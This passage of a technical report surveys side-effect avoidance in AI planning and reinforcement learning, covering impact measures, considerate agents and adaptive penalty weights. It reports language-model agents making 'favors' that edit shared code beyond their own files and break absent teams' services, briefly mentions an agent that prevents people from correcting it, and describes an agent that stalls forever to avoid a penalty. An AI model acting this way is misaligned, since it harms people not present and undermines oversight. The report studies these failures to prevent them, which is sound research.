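The repeats of storage-c show the effect of modelling things that don't matter to the task. storage-c2 has one duplicate of every object except the agents, and storage-c3 has two.

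| Time in seconds | storage-c | storage-c2 | storage-c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard planning | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Compilation (each version) | 0.9 | about 10 | about 50 |
| Fluent-preserving planning | 7.0 | 44.0 | 163.5 |
| Policy-preserving planning | 5.7 | 48.8 | 159.3 |
| Goal-preserving planning | 16.2 | 21.0 | 53.7 |

Klassen and colleagues attribute the increase to their program, which writes out every action for every combination of objects before compiling. They expect that a better program could avoid some of the increase. It is still a drawback for a method meant for large, general-purpose models, where most objects will be irrelevant to any one task.

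In storage-c2 and storage-c3, planning was faster for the goal version than for the other two, even though the goal version has the most to work out. LAMA solved the goal version and LM-Cut solved the others, so the times reflect the planners as well as the compilations. They don't show that goal side effects are easier to avoid in large problems.

The zero-cost actions probably slow the search too. Richter and Westphal point out that if every action costs 0, an estimate based purely on cost may be 0 for every state and give the search no guidance. LM-Cut has a related difficulty because it estimates costs from a simplified problem in which actions never undo anything, so a fluent that starts with the right value always keeps it available. At the start of the search, the planner therefore estimates that it can preserve everything at zero cost. The estimate rises only after the plan has done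 something irreversible.

### How far should the robot go to save a vase?

Because ordinary actions have zero cost in all three compilations, a plan of any length is acceptable if it saves one more item. The robot would take the detour through C even if it required ten thousand moves. Nothing in the objective favors the shorter of two plans with equal scores, either. Klassen and colleagues chose to set these costs to zero, since the technique they borrowed from Keyder and Geffner keeps the original action costs. In their position paper, Klassen and colleagues list the handling of action costs as future work.

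Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, minimise action costs and changes together. They define a plan's disruption as the number of fluents that differ between the initial and final states:

D(π) = |*s*₀ △ *s*′|

The symbol △ denotes the set of fluents that are in exactly one of the two states. Unlike the count of fluent side effects, disruption includes the changes the goal requires. Every plan has to make those changes, so the two counts rank plans the same way. The planner then minimises the action cost plus ω × D(π), where the designer chooses the weight ω.

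Each move costs 1. The direct route has a disruption of 3, because the robot is no longer at A, it is now at B, and the vase is broken. Its total cost is 1 + 3ω. The detour has a disruption of 2 and a total cost of 2 + 2ω. The robot takes the detour if ω is greater than 1, which is when one change is weighted more heavily than one extra move.

The paper gives two compilations. The "lazy" one follows Keyder and Geffner and checks every fluent after the robot has reached the goal. The "eager" one adds no actions. It raises the cost of each existing action by ω for every fluent that the action sets to something other than its initial value. This guides the planner as it builds the plan, but it penalizes changes that the plan later reverses and can penalize the same change twice.

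In the vase example, the eager compilation sends the robot through the vase whatever the value of ω. The direct route still costs 1 + 3ω. On the detour, the move to C costs 1 + 2ω, because the robot leaves A and `at_C` becomes true, and the move to B costs 1 + ω. The detour's total is 2 + 3ω, which is always 1 more than the direct route.

Pozanco and colleagues tested the eager and lazy compilations on 1,847 standard problems from 66 domains, using LM-Cut with a 30-minute limit per problem. The planner solved 948 of the original problems. With ω = 1, it solved 893 of the eager versions but only 123 of the lazy ones. On the problems it solved in every version, the lazy compilation took 10 to 100,000 times as long as standard planning.

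These times may overstate how long an exact count needs to take. As the paper defines it, the lazy compilation lets the planner check the fluents in any order, while Keyder and Geffner recommend a fixed order. With *n* fluents, the planner can therefore be in any of 2ⁿ stages of checking, compared with *n* + 1 under a fixed order. Keyder and Geffner had blamed the lack of a fixed order, along with an uninformative cost estimate, for another team's poor results with an early version of their method.

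Most plans from standard planning were no more disruptive than those from the compilations. With ω = 1,000, where changes matter far more than plan cost, the lazy compilation found a less disruptive plan than standard planning in 46 of 123 problems. With ω = 0.001, where disruption should only decide between plans of equal cost, it did so in 14 of 138. The eager compilation did so in 109 of 869 problems at this low weight, but its plan was more disruptive than the standard one in 7 others. So at the low weight, the planner could reduce disruption in roughly one problem in ten with essentially no increase in plan cost.

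These proportions come from benchmarks not designed with side effects in mind, a shortcoming that Klassen and colleagues had noted in their position paper. Where the trade-off exists, it can be substantial. In one satellite problem, the lowest-cost plan had a cost of 9 and changed 8 fluents, while the least disruptive plan had a cost of 12 and changed 3.

In their preprint, Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025) called the objective new and did not mention *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022). In the version for the 2026 International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling, they describe disruption as similar to that paper's fluent side effects and criticise its method for ignoring plan quality.

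Pozanco and colleagues consider only changed fluents, but a designer could also keep the truck's action costs in the policy and goal versions. In the goal version, counting the other agents' action costs as well would lead the truck to keep the raccoon's path short.

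## Being considerate when outcomes are uncertain

In reinforcement learning, unlike in classical planning, actions may have random outcomes, and the agent maximises its expected reward. Klassen and colleagues took the main idea of their 2022 planning paper from this field, naming three methods as their inspiration. Each method adds an impact measure to the agent's reward. An impact measure quantifies how much the agent changes its environment, or what it can still achieve there.

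### Keeping the agent's own options open

All three methods compare the agent's situation with a reference state, but they choose that state differently.

- Relative reachability, from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), preserves the agent's ability to reach other states. If the agent could reach some state in *n*′ steps from the reference state and now needs *n*, the penalty for that state is max(0, γ^*n*′ − γ^*n*). The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The reference state is the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing in its latest step.
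- Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), preserves the agent's ability to earn other rewards. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. The agent pays for any change, up or down, in how much of each it could earn, compared with doing nothing at that step.
- The future-task method, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, rewards the agent for how quickly it could reach each possible goal state once its current task is over. The reference state is where the agent would be if it had followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start.

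Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, write the reward for attainable utility preservation as

*R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*N*) Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Here *R* is the reward for the task, ∅ means doing nothing, and *Q*ᵢ is the most of the *i*-th auxiliary reward the agent could expect to receive after the given action. *N* is the number of auxiliary rewards, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The auxiliary rewards need not be related to what people want. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that randomly generated ones were enough to make the agent behave conservatively.

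The reference state matters because the world also changes without the agent. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer who will eat it. After that, the agent can no longer do any task involving the sushi, so an agent with no reference state took the dish off the belt. An agent with the baseline policy as its reference left the dish alone, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway.

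Comparing only with the previous step causes a different problem. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Even if the agent looks ahead and is penalized for opening the door, the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once it is outside, the vase breaks by default, so closing the door brings no reward. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run the baseline policy from the start, when the agent is still at home and the vase is intact.

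Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. The exact version avoided every side effect in all but the largest world, where it ran out of memory. In that world, an approximate version that uses a small neural network caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward. They also prove that an agent with no task has no reason to depart from the baseline policy, but only for environments without randomness.

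All three methods measure only what the agent can still do. The Toronto group objects that, under any of them, a tall robot can leave things on a high shelf without penalty. Turner and colleagues raise a more worrying case, in which an agent that maximises its own ability to pursue goals prevents people from correcting it.

### Adding the prospects of others

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) considers other people's prospects instead of the agent's own abilities. As in the planning paper, the others follow fixed policies and act only after the acting agent has finished. The acting agent needs a set of possible value functions *V*, each giving the reward that someone can expect from each state, and a probability *P*(*V*) for each. It does not need to know how many others there are or what actions they can take.

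During the episode, the agent receives α₁ times its ordinary reward. On the final step, it also receives γ · α₂ · *F*(*s*′), where *s*′ is the state it leaves behind. The numbers α₁ and α₂ are the caring coefficients, which weight the agent's own reward and the prospects of others. There are three versions of *F*:

- The average version is Σ *P*(*V*) · *V*(*s*′), the return that others can expect on average.
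- The worst-case version is the lowest *V*(*s*′) among the value functions with positive probability.
- The losses-only version is Σ *P*(*V*) · min(*V*(*s*′), *V*(*s*₀)). The reference state is the initial state *s*₀, and the agent gets no credit for making anyone better off.

These versions behave differently in an experiment where six agents enter a room from different places, one at a time, and each wants to play with a doll. With the average version, the first agent leaves the doll near most of the others. With the worst-case version, it leaves the doll where the farthest agent's trip is as short as possible. With the losses-only version, it puts the doll back where it was, because any move would make things worse for one of the others. An agent that considers only its own future abilities leaves the doll at its own entrance, and one that considers only its task takes the doll away.

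The future-task method is a special case of the average version when there is no discounting (γ = 1), α₁ is 1, and α₂ equals the weight that the future-task method gives to future tasks. Each *V* must also describe how well the acting agent itself could reach one of the possible goal states. If the environment is deterministic as well, the losses-only version matches the future-task method with the initial state as its reference.

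### Peanuts, salt and a missing key

Alamdari and colleagues compared three robots in a simulated kitchen. The first considers only its own task. The second also considers future tasks, but as if it had to do them itself. The third considers the next person's actual abilities. In each cell of the table, the first number is the robot's extra steps and the second is the next person's.

| The robot considers | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
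|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own task | 0 / cannot finish | 0 / cannot finish | 0 / cannot finish | 0 / 0 |
| Its own future abilities | 1 / 0 | 1 / cannot finish | 1 / 1 | 1 / −2 |
| The next person's abilities | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / −2 |

In Salad, the robot only has to close the fridge, and in Cookies it can turn on the oven to save the next person two steps. Each task is the same for anyone, so the second and third robots do equally well.

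In Peanut, cooking contaminates the kitchen. One step of cleaning would be enough for the robot, but the next person has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps. The second robot only cleans, so the person cannot cook. In Salt, the tall robot puts the salt shaker away but may choose the top shelf, which means an extra step for a shorter person.

The second robot uses a simplified version of the future-task method, with no reference state. This probably makes little difference in Peanut and Salt, because the robot would judge the reference state by its own abilities too. A bigger reservation is that the third robot already knew exactly what the next person could do, so the experiment shows the value of knowing about an allergy without requiring the robot to find out about it.

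Another experiment varied α₂. Two agents use a factory, one after the other, to make a box, and there is only one key. When α₂ is 0, the first agent leaves without returning the key, so the second cannot make a box. With a slightly higher α₂, the first agent returns the key, which takes little or no extra effort and helps the second agent a great deal. At still higher values, it also carries materials to the factory for the second agent, and the agents' average reward falls.

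This is because, if we ignore discounting, the formula makes the agent accept a loss *c* to itself for a benefit *b* to the other whenever α₂*b* is greater than α₁*c*. If α₂ is larger than α₁, this includes some favors in which the agent loses more than the other gains.

The coefficients can also differ from person to person. In one example, Alice loses 20 points if anyone walks through her garden, and the agent loses 50 points if it builds a fence. An agent that gives Alice a weight of 1 walks around the garden but doesn't build the fence. With a weight of 10, it builds the fence, and everyone who comes later has to take the longer path. The result depends on whether Alice's 20 points mean the same as 20 extra steps for someone else. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that comparing rewards between people is an old philosophical problem, and that setting the coefficients may not solve it.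 In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) later suggested giving more weight to those with the worst prospects, or combining people's value functions by a vote.

### An agent that never finishes

Because the extra reward arrives only at the end, an agent may put off finishing when that reward's expected value is negative. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, both caring coefficients are 1, γ is 0.9, and the next person's expected reward is −20 points. Finishing now gives the robot −1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19. If it wanders around the kitchen forever, discounting limits its total loss to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points. The robot therefore never finishes, and the next person never gets to use the kitchen.

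Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with the average version if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish. Going on forever would then give an infinitely negative total reward, while finishing would give a finite one. The problem does not arise in the planning paper, because a sequence of actions that never reaches the goal is not a plan.

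### Planning when actions can fail

Reinforcement learning deals with uncertainty by averaging over outcomes, so the agent needs their probabilities or enough experience to learn what to expect. Fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning does not use probabilities. The model lists the possible outcomes of each action, and the agent sees which one occurred. Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2023), in *PRP Rebooted*, distinguish three kinds of plan:

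- A weak plan reaches the goal if the outcomes happen to be the right ones.
- A strong plan reaches the goal in a finite number of steps whatever the outcomes.
- A strong cyclic plan may have to repeat actions but always leaves a way to the goal. It works if outcomes are fair, meaning that an action repeated forever eventually has each of its possible outcomes.

The 2022 planning paper does not cover FOND planning. In their position paper, Klassen and colleagues mention it only as an example of a restricted setting in which researchers could study side effects. The following sketch of the choices an extension to FOND planning would require is original to this report.

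Suppose the wildlife truck can make three attempts at cleaning, and each may leave the oil where it is. The truck could then end up in several different final states, and the planner has to combine their goal scores into one number. If it uses the worst score, trying to clean doesn't improve the result, because all three attempts might fail and the score would be 3, the same as without cleaning. But if failed attempts don't use up the truck's supplies, it can repeat each cleaning until it works. If outcomes are fair, this guarantees a score of 1, as in the original problem.

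An average score would reward the truck for trying to clean, but computing it requires probabilities that a FOND model does not contain. An average also treats the certain loss of one goal the same as a one-in-three chance of losing all three. One compromise is to minimise the worst score and break ties by the best possible score, which would be enough to get the truck to try cleaning.

The planner also needs a definition of when a goal counts as reachable, since the animals' actions may fail too. Suppose the oil leaves the raccoon only a path over thin ice, which may break and strand it. The raccoon then has a weak plan for reaching the fountain but no strong or strong cyclic plan. The truck has done no harm if possible success is enough, but it has made the fountain unreachable if success must be certain.

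The stricter test can miss side effects because *H* can contain only goals that were reachable under it at the start. If the raccoon's original path also crossed thin ice, the fountain would not be in *H*, and the truck could block access to it completely without a penalty. A planner could instead record whether each goal was certain, possible or impossible before and after the plan, and penalize every step down from certain to possible or from possible to impossible.

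Existing planners would also need some work, because the compilations for side effects need the lowest-cost plan. PR2, the planner in *PRP Rebooted*, outperformed four leading FOND planners in 17 of 18 domains, but it stops once it finds a strong cyclic plan.

FOND planning can also represent agents that act while the plan is running, which the 2022 paper leaves out. *Planning for a Single Agent in a Multi-Agent Environment Using FOND* (Muise, Felli and colleagues, 2016) treats other agents' actions as uncertain outcomes of the planning agent's own actions. To keep large problems manageable, it uses the other agents' goals to pick out the actions they might plausibly take, and this improved the solutions. The planner was trying to reach its own goal, but it used much the same information as *H* contains.

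A side-effect score for this setting would need a new reference state. If the planner compared outcomes with the initial state, the truck would again have a reason to undo what others had done. The planner could compare them with the result of doing nothing instead, but doing nothing would also have several possible outcomes. Krakovna and colleagues' proof leaves this case open.

### Favors that harm absent teams

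In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) studied a similar harm among language-model agents. Two agents work on separate tasks in a small code repository, and each can edit only the files it owns. One needs a change to a file that the other owns. It is supposed to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer has stopped responding. The owner can still make the change, which the researchers call a favor, but other teams who are not there to object may have services that depend on the same file.

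In the "trap" tasks, the obvious change breaks an absent team's service, although a safe alternative exists. For example, an agent may need more data per page than a shared limit of 100 allows. Raising the limit to 1,000 would change it for every service, but the agent could instead add a separate limit for one service. A favor counts as harmful if it makes an absent team's tests fail and undoing it fixes them. Across four models, 43.7% of the favors on trap tasks were harmful. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused almost no harm, while the rates for the other three models ranged from 25% to 75.2%.

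The researchers then tried to reduce the harm with one model, GPT-6 Luna, in 20 runs of ten trap tasks per condition. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the percentages.

| Condition | Tasks with a favor | Harmful share of favors | Harmful favors in 200 tasks | Safe favors in 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 107 |
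| Feedback listing the edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 123 |
| Feedback identifying the code at fault | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favors, but agents in that condition also received repeated feedback about harm, so the result does not isolate the penalty's effect. Feedback without a penalty prevented nearly as much harm and preserved more of the useful favors. In one matched pair of runs, the owner made a safe change when there was no penalty, but endorsed the same change without making it when there was one.

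Choudhury and colleagues gave the agents a stricter instruction, on a mix of trap and harmless tasks, to edit only what their own task required. The favors stopped completely, but the agents that needed a change then failed all their tasks.

The researchers could measure harm because they had written tests for the absent teams. Those tests serve the same purpose as *H*, and somebody has to supply them.

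### Setting the weight of a penalty

Each of these penalties has a weight that someone must choose. If it is too low, the agent ignores the harm, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing useful. Krakovna and colleagues used the highest weight that still let the agent complete its task. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight as the agent works. Their impact measure generalises attainable utility preservation:

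Δ(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|

Each *q*ᵢ can be any function that scores actions, and *a*₀ is a safe baseline action, such as doing nothing. The agent takes the action with the highest *U*(*s*, *a*) − λΔ(*s*, *a*), where *U* is its own score for the action. It then observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and adds η(ℓ − α) to the weight λ, where α is the average loss the designer will accept and η is a step size. The weight therefore rises when the loss is above α and falls when it is below α.

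Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first *T* actions is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/*T*

Here λ₀ is the starting weight, and λ̄ is a weight high enough that the agent always chooses the baseline action. If α is 0.05, λ̄ is 3, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, the limit is 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000. The result holds for any sequence of states, even one an adversary chooses.

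The proof assumes that the baseline action never does harm, that every other action has a positive Δ, and that the agent learns its loss after each action. Overman and Bayati also give weaker limits for delayed or noisy feedback. The guarantee concerns how often harm happens in the long run, so they consider the method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. A robot could break a vase on one trip in twenty and still meet a 5% target.

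Since *q*ᵢ can be any score, a designer could use it to measure what other people can still do, which would answer the objection about the tall robot. But Δ counts improvements as well as losses, so a robot could receive as large a penalty for moving the salt to a more convenient shelf as for moving it out of reach.
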